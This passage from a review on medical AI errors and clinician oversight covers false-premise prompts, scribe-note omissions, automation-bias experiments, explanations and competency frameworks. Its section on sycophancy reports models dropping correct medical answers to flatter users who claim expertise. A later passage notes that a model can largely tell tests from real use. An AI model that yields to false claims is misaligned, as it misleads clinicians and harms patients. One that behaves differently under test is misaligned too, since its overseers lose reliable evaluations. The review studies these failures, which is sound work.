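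When some of the same researchers repeated the test with GPT-5, it adopted the false detail in 65% of runs without the warning and 7.67% with it (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). The newer model did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and far better with it. A clinician who had learned from GPT-4o that a warning cuts the problem by about half would have underestimated both how often GPT-5 failed without the warning and how much the warning helped.

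These rates do not describe ordinary clinical use, because doctors don't enter made-up diseases. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classifies the original test as one that does not mimic real situations. But real prompts do sometimes contain false details, such as an allergy copied from an old record, a misheard drug name or a half-remembered guideline.

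*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one plausible false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions. In one example, a false threshold presented as official guidance led a model to switch from the correct management of a melanoma to the wrong one. Average accuracy across 11 model setups, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. False sentences presented as coming from a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure overturned the most correct answers, at 69.5%.

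Accuracy on the original questions poorly predicted how well a model kept its correct answers after a sentence was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, had the best original score, 83.5%, but lost 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning, started at 81.3% and lost 36.1%. Some of the lost answers may not be true errors, since clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the official answer was still clearly correct after the added sentence in only 84.3% of cases.

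In the same experiment, models overturned only 18.7% of their correct answers when the prompt included a true sentence supporting the right answer as well as false ones supporting the others. The stronger commercial models overturned fewer than 10%. A clinician relying on a remembered threshold may therefore reduce the risk of error by pasting in the guideline itself. They can also check an odd-looking detail in the chart or a reference work, then ask again in a new conversation without it. If the recommendation changes, it depended on that detail.

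### Agreement with the user's mistaken view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers toward the user's stated beliefs at the expense of accuracy. It probably arises partly because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often like to be agreed with. Suppose a doctor asks whether amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, could explain a patient's swollen ankles. The model correctly answers that it could. The doctor replies that, as a cardiologist, they have never seen this, and the model withdraws its answer and suggests a scan for blood clots.

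In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials of such exchanges, using 500 medical questions and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After a model answered correctly, a simulated user contradicted it with a false claim, and the model adopted the claim in 7.0% of trials. The rate was only 2.5% when the claim was already in the opening question. Rates also varied widely between models, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. GPT-OSS-120B was also the automated judge of all the answers, so its own low rate calls for some caution, although its judgments agreed closely with human ones in a sample.

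Models gave way more often when users claimed a medical background. They gave way to 9.0% of challenges from users who claimed to be physicians, 8.2% from medical students and 5.8% from nurses, compared with 5.1% from laypeople. They also gave way more often to a bare contradiction (8.7%) than to one that cited several invented sources (5.7%). So a doctor who confidently states a wrong opinion without citing sources is among the users least likely to be corrected.

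Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a poor check, because a model may change its answer simply because it was challenged. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, researchers challenged several older models' answers to 237 exam questions. After three rounds, GPT-4o had changed 41 right answers to wrong ones and 18 wrong answers to right ones. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the counts were 43 and 10.

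Models from 2025 showed the same pattern on image questions. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. A user posing as a senior physician had the strongest effect.

A better check is to ask the question neutrally in a new conversation, without giving an opinion or a job title, and then look up the point in a drug reference or guideline. Clinicians need to do this when the model agrees with them, which is when they are least likely to think of it. The model's agreement should not count as a second opinion if the doctor gave their own view first.

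### Omissions and insertions in scribe notes

An ambient scribe can mishear a drug name. When it drafts the note, it has to leave out most of what people said, and it may omit an important remark. It may also insert what notes of that kind usually contain, such as "lungs clear" after a visit in which nobody listened to the patient's chest. Language models can also misread negations. In a study described in *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy*, GPT-4 had trouble with terms such as "unhelmeted" when extracting helmet use from clinical notes.

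Insertions and omissions need different checks. To find insertions, the clinician checks whether each item in the draft was actually said or done, starting with drugs, doses, allergies and examination results. Rereading the draft will not reveal an omission, so the clinician needs to compare the draft with something else, such as the transcript or a few points jotted down before opening it.

Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, studied what happens when students combine their own notes with a scribe's. In May 2025, all 104 first-year students at Yale's medical school examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Abridge's AI scribe drafted another note from a recording of the visit. Forty-seven students volunteered to revise their notes after seeing the scribe's version. Trained raters scored ten parts of each note without knowing which notes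 were which.

Nine parts showed no clear change. Only the chief complaint, the opening line that states why the patient came, got worse. Its average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100, fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which only 8 of the 47 scribe notes included in that line. Some students had evidently replaced their own fuller line with the scribe's shorter one.

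The statistical evidence is weak (P = .05 for one of ten comparisons, with no correction for multiple testing), but the missing durations are a believable explanation. Over half of the students agreed that the scribe's note left out important details, so many had noticed the general problem even as this line got worse. Of the 12 students with the lowest original scores, 9 improved, while 8 of those in the top quarter declined. Extreme scores tend to move toward the average on a second measurement, so this doesn't show that scribes help weak students.

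The trial probably understates the risk in a clinic, because these students had written a complete note before seeing the scribe's, whereas a busy doctor usually starts from the scribe's draft. The trial also provides no evidence about insertions, because the researchers did not score the scribe's notes for false statements.

### Practicing for rarer errors

Plain factual errors have become much less common. A chart from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows error rates of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% to 3.8% for three versions of GPT-5 on a set of difficult health conversations. The decline continued in 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in August, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant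 on difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further substantial drop in errors, measured on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra also scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinicians' tasks, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That score measures how well answers meet criteria written by physicians, not the percentage of answers that are correct. None of these figures gives the chance that a particular answer on a particular ward is false.

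Progress on misleading prompts has been less even. GPT-5 made far fewer plain factual errors than GPT-4o, but it adopted invented details more often when nobody warned it. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that, on a general test of false premises, Claude Mythos Preview answered honestly 80.0% of the time, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports markedly less fabrication and sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. It also says that Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on its behavior so far. Test scores are therefore a slightly less certain guide to how the model will behave in the clinic.

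Lessons built on old failures can give students false confidence. A student who has seen a slide of ChatGPT inventing references may try the same prompt on a current model, get real ones, and conclude that the problem is over. Teachers should give the model and date with every example. They should also spend more time teaching students to leave opinions out of the question, confirm doubtful details before asking, and supply the source text, because these habits address the errors that have been slower to disappear.

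Rare errors are also hard to learn about from experience. If one scribe draft in five contains a serious mistake, a student who reviews 20 drafts is almost certain to see one. If the rate is one in a hundred, the student has an 82% chance of seeing none, and learns from 20 clean drafts that checking is a waste of time. Yet a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would still face about one serious mistake a week. Practice therefore needs seeded errors, which a teacher adds to outputs on purpose, mixed with plenty of correct drafts. OpenAI found that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians, so a learner who habitually rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will often reject the better answer.

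## Why do clinicians accept wrong outputs?

Clinicians accept wrong outputs mainly because they have reason to check less when a tool is usually right, and because its wrong answers look just like its right ones. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled whether the advice was right and gave participants no training in spotting errors. The results therefore provide a baseline for any course to improve on.

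### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a doctor starts antibiotics after a false sepsis alert even though the patient's fast heartbeat has another obvious cause. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse sees that a patient has become confused and breathless but calls nobody because no alert has appeared. Complacency, a related term, means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. A complacent nurse might not have looked at the patient long enough to notice the confusion.

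Researchers used to study automation bias and complacency separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and argues that attention connects them. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Suppose a nurse has six patients and a monitor that almost never misses anything. Looking at the monitor less often frees up time for the patients, and on most days nothing goes wrong, but when the monitor does fail, the nurse is attending to something else.

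Many psychologists had regarded automation bias as a flaw in judgment, in which people use software's advice as a shortcut instead of weighing the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on attention. Suppose a radiologist misses a tumor that the software did not mark. The radiologist may have seen the shadow and dismissed it because it was unmarked, which is an error of judgment, or searched that part of the image too briefly to see it, which is an error of attention. Telling radiologists to trust their own eyes might prevent the first mistake but would do little about the second.

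Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Their review covered research on older kinds of automation. Recent trials with physicians trained in AI test the claim about training more directly.

### When the software misses something

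*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from Britain's breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool. The tool marked suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in 28, missing a cancer in 14 and marking a harmless area in the other 14.

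For the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found about ten of the 14 cancers without the AI but only five or six with it. Readers also paused their gaze on the image slightly less often in these cases, 0.44 times per second with the AI compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers interpreted this as reduced search effort and saw no such change when the AI was right.

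This only partly supports the attentional account. The rate of pauses fell by about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Readers may also have looked at some of the missed cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

Readers did better with the AI even on the normal mammograms it falsely marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when working alone. With the AI, only two did, although it had put three marks on the images. The marks' scores of 35, 35 and 10 may have reassured the readers. The tool displayed every area that scored 10 or more, so many of its "false positives" may have been weak suspicions. The experiment is therefore a much better test of omission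 errors than of commission errors.

The study was small, used one company's software, and tested readers who had little experience working with AI. The readers always read the images without AI first, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the images a second time. But a second look seems more likely to help readers than to halve the number of cancers they find.

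These results don't mean that AI makes screening worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. Radiologists can miss some cancers because the AI missed them and still find more overall with its help. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong, so their figures show what happens when it fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

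### When the software gives wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues found one of the largest effects of wrong advice. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

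Sánchez reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

The main weakness is that the researchers invented the AI's advice and made it wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The two percentages for each group also come from different mammograms, so some of the gap could be due to harder cases. But harder cases are unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points, given how the researchers selected the errors.

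Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested a more realistic failure, in which a model is systematically biased. The Hospitalist reports that they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Each participant saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Accuracy was 73% on the two cases shown without AI. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3.

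Most of the loss was in specificity, so these were mainly commission errors. The harm from a biased prediction was almost four times the benefit from a standard one, so if the same figures held on a ward, the AI would do more harm than good once about one prediction in five was biased. But the participants were younger than average and were answering a survey. On a ward, they could have examined the patient again or asked for another test.

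Nursing students were just as vulnerable in an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). The 450 students and 12 licensed nurses acted as staff monitoring patients remotely. Each reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Sometimes they had no AI help, and sometimes they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

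Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. If performance was measured as the gap between the two levels of concern, a drop of more than 100% means that participants were more worried about the wrong patients. All of them could see the patients' vital signs, so they had the evidence they needed to disagree with the predictions. The main limitations are that 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond, and that a concern rating is only a rough guide to whether someone would call for help.

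*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the randomized trial of 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it over having no explanation. A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit, so it doesn't prove that correct explanations are useless to beginners. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that a lack of supervision may help explain the result, since students in another study learned to appraise AI outputs over time, perhaps because experienced clinicians were guiding them.

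Clinicians can also hold on to a wrong output after seeing evidence against it. DHInsights describes an experiment in which an AI classified patients with a fictitious disease as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Doctors then saw that the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, so the classification was useless, but they still judged the AI's recommendations mostly correct. Clinicians who interpret results in light of the AI's labels are less likely to notice that the labels are wrong, and therefore less likely to report it.

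### Does expertise protect?

Experience reduced the harm from wrong outputs in most experiments that compared experienced clinicians with beginners, but much of it often remained. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study averaged more than 15 years of practice, and their accuracy was still 37 points lower when the advice was wrong.

Smaller studies made similar comparisons. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested nine readers who looked for bulges in the arteries on brain scans.

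In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four children. For two of the children, software highlighted behaviors linked to autism and suggested a diagnosis.

| Experiment | What the figures measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms, Cologne | Right category despite wrong advice | 19.8% | 45.5% |
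| Mammograms, Milan | Followed wrong advice shown before their own decision | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Brain aneurysms | Scans rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false AI finding | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |
| Autism records | Right decision despite wrong advice | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

All four comparisons favor experience, but the groups were tiny in every study except Dratsch's. The autism result is especially fragile because it rests on ten decisions about two children. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one child's record saying the child had autism, while the software suggested the child did not. Four of the six participants who saw that suggestion still got the answer wrong, as did three of the six who read the same record without the software.

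The autism study also shows why resisting wrong advice doesn't prove that clinicians can tell it from right advice. When the software was right, fully trained clinicians made the correct decision in 9 of 16 cases and trainees in 11 of 16. The numbers are too small to show a real difference, but they are consistent with the fully trained clinicians being less willing to take any advice, right or wrong.

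The best evidence that expertise protects against wrong AI advice comes from a 2026 experiment on skin disease by Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training often deferred to wrong advice, while primary care clinicians were not misled by it. The comparison is uneven because the public decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians listed diseases that might explain an image. However, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students given the same task as the clinicians deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did.

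These primary care doctors resisted bad advice, but Dratsch's specialists did not. Xu's explanation is that an experienced clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's answer with it, whereas a beginner uses the answer to form an opinion. Radiologists assigning BI-RADS categories may be easier to influence, because one who is unsure which of two neighboring categories fits has no firm answer to compare with the AI's. The researchers also found that the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most. Skill at the particular task may therefore protect a clinician more than seniority does, and a senior doctor working outside their specialty may be as easy to mislead as a junior one.

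A broader review gives only modest support to the idea that experts are more resistant. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, examined 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Eleven measured how expertise affected the use of AI advice. In four, experts followed the AI less often than novices did, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Two studies found specifically that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

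### Do explanations help?

Many people also believe that clinicians would catch more errors if the AI explained its answers, such as with a heatmap that colors the parts of an image that most influenced the model, or a written rationale from a language model. In principle, a clinician who sees a bad reason can reject the answer.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea under favorable conditions. About half of their participants saw explanations, and those for the biased models visibly highlighted irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which is not a sign of a lung or heart problem. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them. Jabbour called the result surprising because she had expected clinicians to notice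 the model's incorrect behavior.

The nursing students in Ohio also made little use of explanations. The AI's notes sometimes pointed to data that did not support its prediction, but the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and participants mostly followed the bar.

Written rationales may be worse, because a well-written one can make a wrong answer sound right. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues asked ten readers to diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that higher-quality rationales reduced the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, the model mistook a tumor of the lung's lining for a different cancer and supported its answer with an accurate-sounding description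 of the scan. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, a good rationale for a correct diagnosis of a fungal infection persuaded all five readers, three of whom had initially been wrong.

Song and colleagues did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A model may write its most convincing rationales for wrong diagnoses that resemble the right one, and readers might have accepted those diagnoses anyway. Their result still agrees with the skin disease experiment, in which language-model explanations produced the largest fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong, about 21%, and left people more confident in their wrong answers. Clinicians in that experiment did best with a prediction and no explanation. Experience helped in Song's study too, cutting the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%.

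The Milan mammogram experiment suggests the opposite. When radiologists saw wrong advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The rate fell most among the least experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0%. This is a substantial benefit, but the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms. Although the rounds were at least a month apart, familiarity with the images could account for some of the improvement.

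Jackson and colleagues found the same disagreement across the wider literature. Of 13 studies that measured performance with explanations, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%.

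These results may depend on how much work an explanation saves the person checking the model's answer. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than blindly accepting it. A breast radiologist can quickly see that a highlighted patch is normal tissue. Checking a fluent paragraph about a rare tumor takes much longer than agreeing with it. This does not fully explain Jabbour's result, since her participants could see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. Perhaps these hospital clinicians, who read fewer images than radiologists, did not realize what a highlight on bone implied about the prediction.

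### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians also reject correct outputs, a mistake called under-reliance, and in some experiments they do this far more often than they accept wrong ones. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment in which dermatologists gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist accepted the correction in only 139 (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 (86%).

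Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite similar findings from Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini in *Calibrating Reliance*. In experiments where AI gave second opinions on diagnoses, rejecting good advice was both more common and more damaging than accepting bad advice. Sánchez also describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. That difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the doctors may have asked it poor questions or not used it much, so the gap between 76% and 92% doesn't measure how often they saw a right answer and rejected it. But they missed most of the available benefit.

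The timing of the advice probably helps determine whether a study finds too much reliance or too little. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. In the skin disease experiment, users who saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis deferred to the AI more. This is the main argument for an unaided first read, in which clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the output.

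The protection is far from complete. In Milan, radiologists who had already made their own assessment still changed a correct answer to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed wrong advice shown before their assessment. Jackson and colleagues also mention a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. If the tool is usually more accurate than the clinician, an unaided first read may prevent some commission errors but lead clinicians to reject more of the tool's corrections.

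The dermatologists abandoned a correct answer in 82 cases where the AI was wrong and corrected a mistake in 139 where it was right. Ignoring the AI would have prevented the 82 errors but lost the 139 corrections, so even these skeptical doctors would have done worse without it. A course that only made them more suspicious would have addressed the smaller of their two problems.

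## What do competency frameworks and regulators ask clinicians to know?

Competency frameworks are published lists of what learners should be able to do at each stage of training. Those on AI usually include checking outputs for errors and bias, but they rarely specify which errors or how many a clinician should catch. The few existing legal duties make doctors and hospitals responsible for checking, but generally don't require anyone to test whether they can do it.

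Learners can meet many of these expectations without ever finding an error, for instance by explaining AI's limitations in an essay.

### The AAMC's national list

The most ambitious American list covers a whole medical career, from the first year of medical school to courses for practicing doctors. AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* describes the plan for writing it. A working group of self-nominated volunteers would review the literature and draft competencies through a consensus exercise, followed by focus groups and a modified Delphi process. In a Delphi process, participants typically rate each item, see the others' ratings, and rate it again. A first draft was open for comment until April 30, 2026, according to AAMC's *GIR News and Business* (2026), and the AAMC has since published the competencies.

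The project's aims include establishing a shared grounding in AI concepts and in the ethical and legal issues, and preparing doctors to "effectively use, evaluate, and collaborate around AI technologies." Of these aims, "evaluate" comes closest to detection, but it is ambiguous. A hospital committee evaluates a sepsis model by comparing thousands of scores with patient outcomes, which takes different skills from evaluating one alert by going to see the patient, as a nurse does.

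A Delphi process is a reasonable way to find out what educators agree doctors should learn, but it can't show that the resulting items are teachable or that doctors who meet them catch more errors. The AAMC also planned to supply case studies and vignettes, which may be more useful to teachers than the items because a class on errors needs examples.

### How much there is to choose from

*What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a scoping review in *npj Digital Medicine*, screened 4,071 records and found 54 studies from 22 countries that proposed AI competencies for medical students. The reviewers extracted 564 statements from these studies and condensed them into seven domains, 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives.

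Critical appraisal of AI output is one of the seven domains and was a recurring emphasis, along with ethical and legal oversight and an understanding of AI methods and data. The idea that doctors should check outputs is therefore already popular, but most of the 54 sources were editorials or opinion pieces, so their agreement is weak evidence about what works in a classroom.

### Checking outputs as a student's task

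AAMC's *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026) gives a more detailed list. It is a matrix for learners from the International Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence (IACAI), which the AAMC convened with four international organizations. Each of its 12 domains has recommendations for everyone from individual students to international consortia.

In the foundation skills domain, students should learn to evaluate AI outputs "for accuracy, bias, completeness, and relevance" and form habits of verification. In the ethics domain, they should check AI-generated content against authoritative sources before using it and document how they verified it. These items require students to check each output as well as understand that AI has limits. Checking for completeness is particularly useful for scribe notes, where the error may be a missing sentence.

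However, the foundation item is about bringing AI into a student's own "learning processes." Checking a chatbot's explanation of kidney function against a textbook is good practice, but a textbook can't confirm a patient's sepsis score. The matrix has a separate domain for clinical skills and training. In the domains on foundations and ethics, "hallucinations" appear in a recommendation about school policy, not among the student's tasks.

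The matrix also encourages students to experiment with AI tools where little is at stake and to treat unexpected outputs as chances to learn. This is an easy way to become familiar with a tool, but students learn only from the errors they notice, and a fluent false statement may not seem unexpected.

### Checking at each stage of training

*AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more clearly how the skill should develop. It reviews 23 articles on AI in American medical education and groups competencies into knowledge, practical skills, and attitudes such as trust. The framework's fourth part, "embedded," means teaching these throughout a career rather than only in a short course.

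Before clinical placements, students learn that machine learning produces probabilities and learn to recognize automation bias. On placements, they interpret measures such as sensitivity and AUROC and appraise AI tools during ward rounds. Residents practice verifying outputs on cases in their own specialty. Practicing doctors learn to choose tools and oversee their use.

The order in AI-PACE makes sense for teaching, but students may need the practical skills sooner. Some students in Brennan's survey had already used ChatGPT for clinical notes in their first or second year, and under AI-PACE they would learn the term "automation bias" before they were required to practice checking a note.

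McGrath and colleagues also say that clinicians should avoid both over-reliance and "algorithm aversion," or unwarranted skepticism, and that teachers should drop the old criticism that language models merely repeat probable words. This advice is close to appropriate reliance, and it matters because the dermatologists described earlier rejected most of the AI's correct advice when their own first answer was wrong.

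The framework suggests assessing an AI output as one would a junior colleague's work, with attention to the tasks where the AI tends to fail. Good supervisors also check some of a junior's tasks more closely than others. But questioning a language model is less reliable than questioning a junior doctor. A junior doctor can usually say whether they listened to the patient's chest, whereas a language model may withdraw a correct answer simply because a doctor objected to it.

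AI-PACE is based on limited evidence. One person screened the 643 records from the search, and the review was designed to map existing frameworks, not to evaluate whether any of them worked.

### What teachers need to know

Teachers need to be able to check AI outputs themselves before they can teach students to do it. *AI Competencies for Medical Educators* (Billings, Gaynier and colleagues, 2025) lists competencies for teachers, and AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies for Medical Educators* distinguishes this list from the national competencies. According to the list, teachers should be able to describe what affects an AI's accuracy, understand the sources of bias in its data and outputs, and identify automation bias.

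Clinicians should also check whether outputs fit the purpose of the task. This is a weaker test than checking whether they are true. The invented scribe note that listed apixaban fit its purpose well because it was complete and readable, but it was wrong because the patient had stopped taking the drug.

One suggestion on the list is to use AI to create "non-examples" (examples of how something should not be done) for students to analyze. A teacher could prepare faulty AI outputs the same way, although the list doesn't include this use.

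Some of what clinicians need to know is medicine rather than AI. CHEST Physician reports on a 2025 conference where teams from eight medical schools discussed AI in medical education. According to Richard Schwartzstein of Harvard Medical School, one theme was that trainees still need to learn physiology and be able to identify mistakes and "hallucinations" in AI-generated information. The skin disease experiment supports this view if experienced clinicians resisted wrong advice because they already had a diagnosis in mind. A school that cut physiology to make room for an AI course could make its students worse at catching errors.

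The frameworks' agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because they share contributors and content. Haibo Wang of Sun Yat-sen University co-wrote AI-PACE and is a member of the IACAI, according to AAMC's *International Advisory Council for AI*. Lisa Howley and Alison Whelan of the AAMC, two of the committee's collaborating partners, had already presented on physician competencies with the AMA's Kimberly Lomis (Lomis, Howley and Whelan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence In & For Medical Education*). Billings and colleagues matched each section of their list to the committee's 2025 framework. Sharing work in this way is sensible, but the lists overlap too much to count as separate findings.

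### The NHS and nursing

In 2022, Health Education England, which then ran training for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and the NHS AI Lab published two reports on healthcare workers' confidence in AI. Their goal was "appropriate confidence" for the tool and decision at hand, not simply more confidence, and they discussed automation bias as one obstacle to it. They also recommended training on particular products in addition to general education about AI. The reports came out just before ChatGPT, so they don't cover today's chatbots or the fabrications in their answers.

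In nursing, the American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Essentials* (2021) has a domain on informatics and healthcare technologies, which covers using technology to gather data, document care and deliver it safely. The domain covers information technology in general, so a nursing school can meet it without a class on how AI fails.

The six letters of Stephanie Hoelscher and Ashley Pugh's N.U.R.S.E.S. framework (2025) stand for the parts of AI literacy, and R is for recognizing AI pitfalls. A nurse who remembers the R has a reminder to look for problems, but still needs to learn what they look like in the tools on the ward.

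### What is binding

None of these frameworks binds a doctor or nurse by itself. A framework gains force when an accreditor, a licensing board or an employer adopts it. The AAMC set out to align its competencies with accreditation standards, which should make adoption easier. In nursing, the *Essentials* already have force because a major accreditor of American nursing programs builds on them.

The Milestones may be the most promising way to reach residents. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education already requires American programs to rate their trainees on these sets of competencies, so an item on checking AI outputs would be harder to ignore there than in a separate document. The AMA has also adopted a policy of expanding AI training across medical education, as Garvey reports, but can't compel schools to follow it.

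Licensing authorities have concentrated on who is responsible for errors. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Texas went further in 2025 with a law that lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis only if they follow the medical board's standards when reviewing the records it creates. The law doesn't require them to show any skill at finding errors.

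The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to detect faulty outputs. Under the 2024 text, companies that supply high-risk AI must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and override it. The same provision mentions automation bias. Hospitals and other organizations that use the AI must monitor it, report serious incidents, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

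High-risk AI includes most software that needs an outside safety assessment as a medical device. The 2024 text delayed the rules for such products until August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay, to as late as August 2028. As of December 2026, hospitals don't yet have these duties for AI in medical devices.

A broader rule that took effect in February 2025 required organizations that supply or use AI to do their best to give their staff enough AI literacy for the setting. It prescribed no curriculum or exam, so a hospital could respond with a lecture on general concepts. In 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this duty with one requiring governments and the Commission itself to encourage training. A hospital therefore can't rely on the 2024 wording alone to know what it must do.

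### Which failures the lists name

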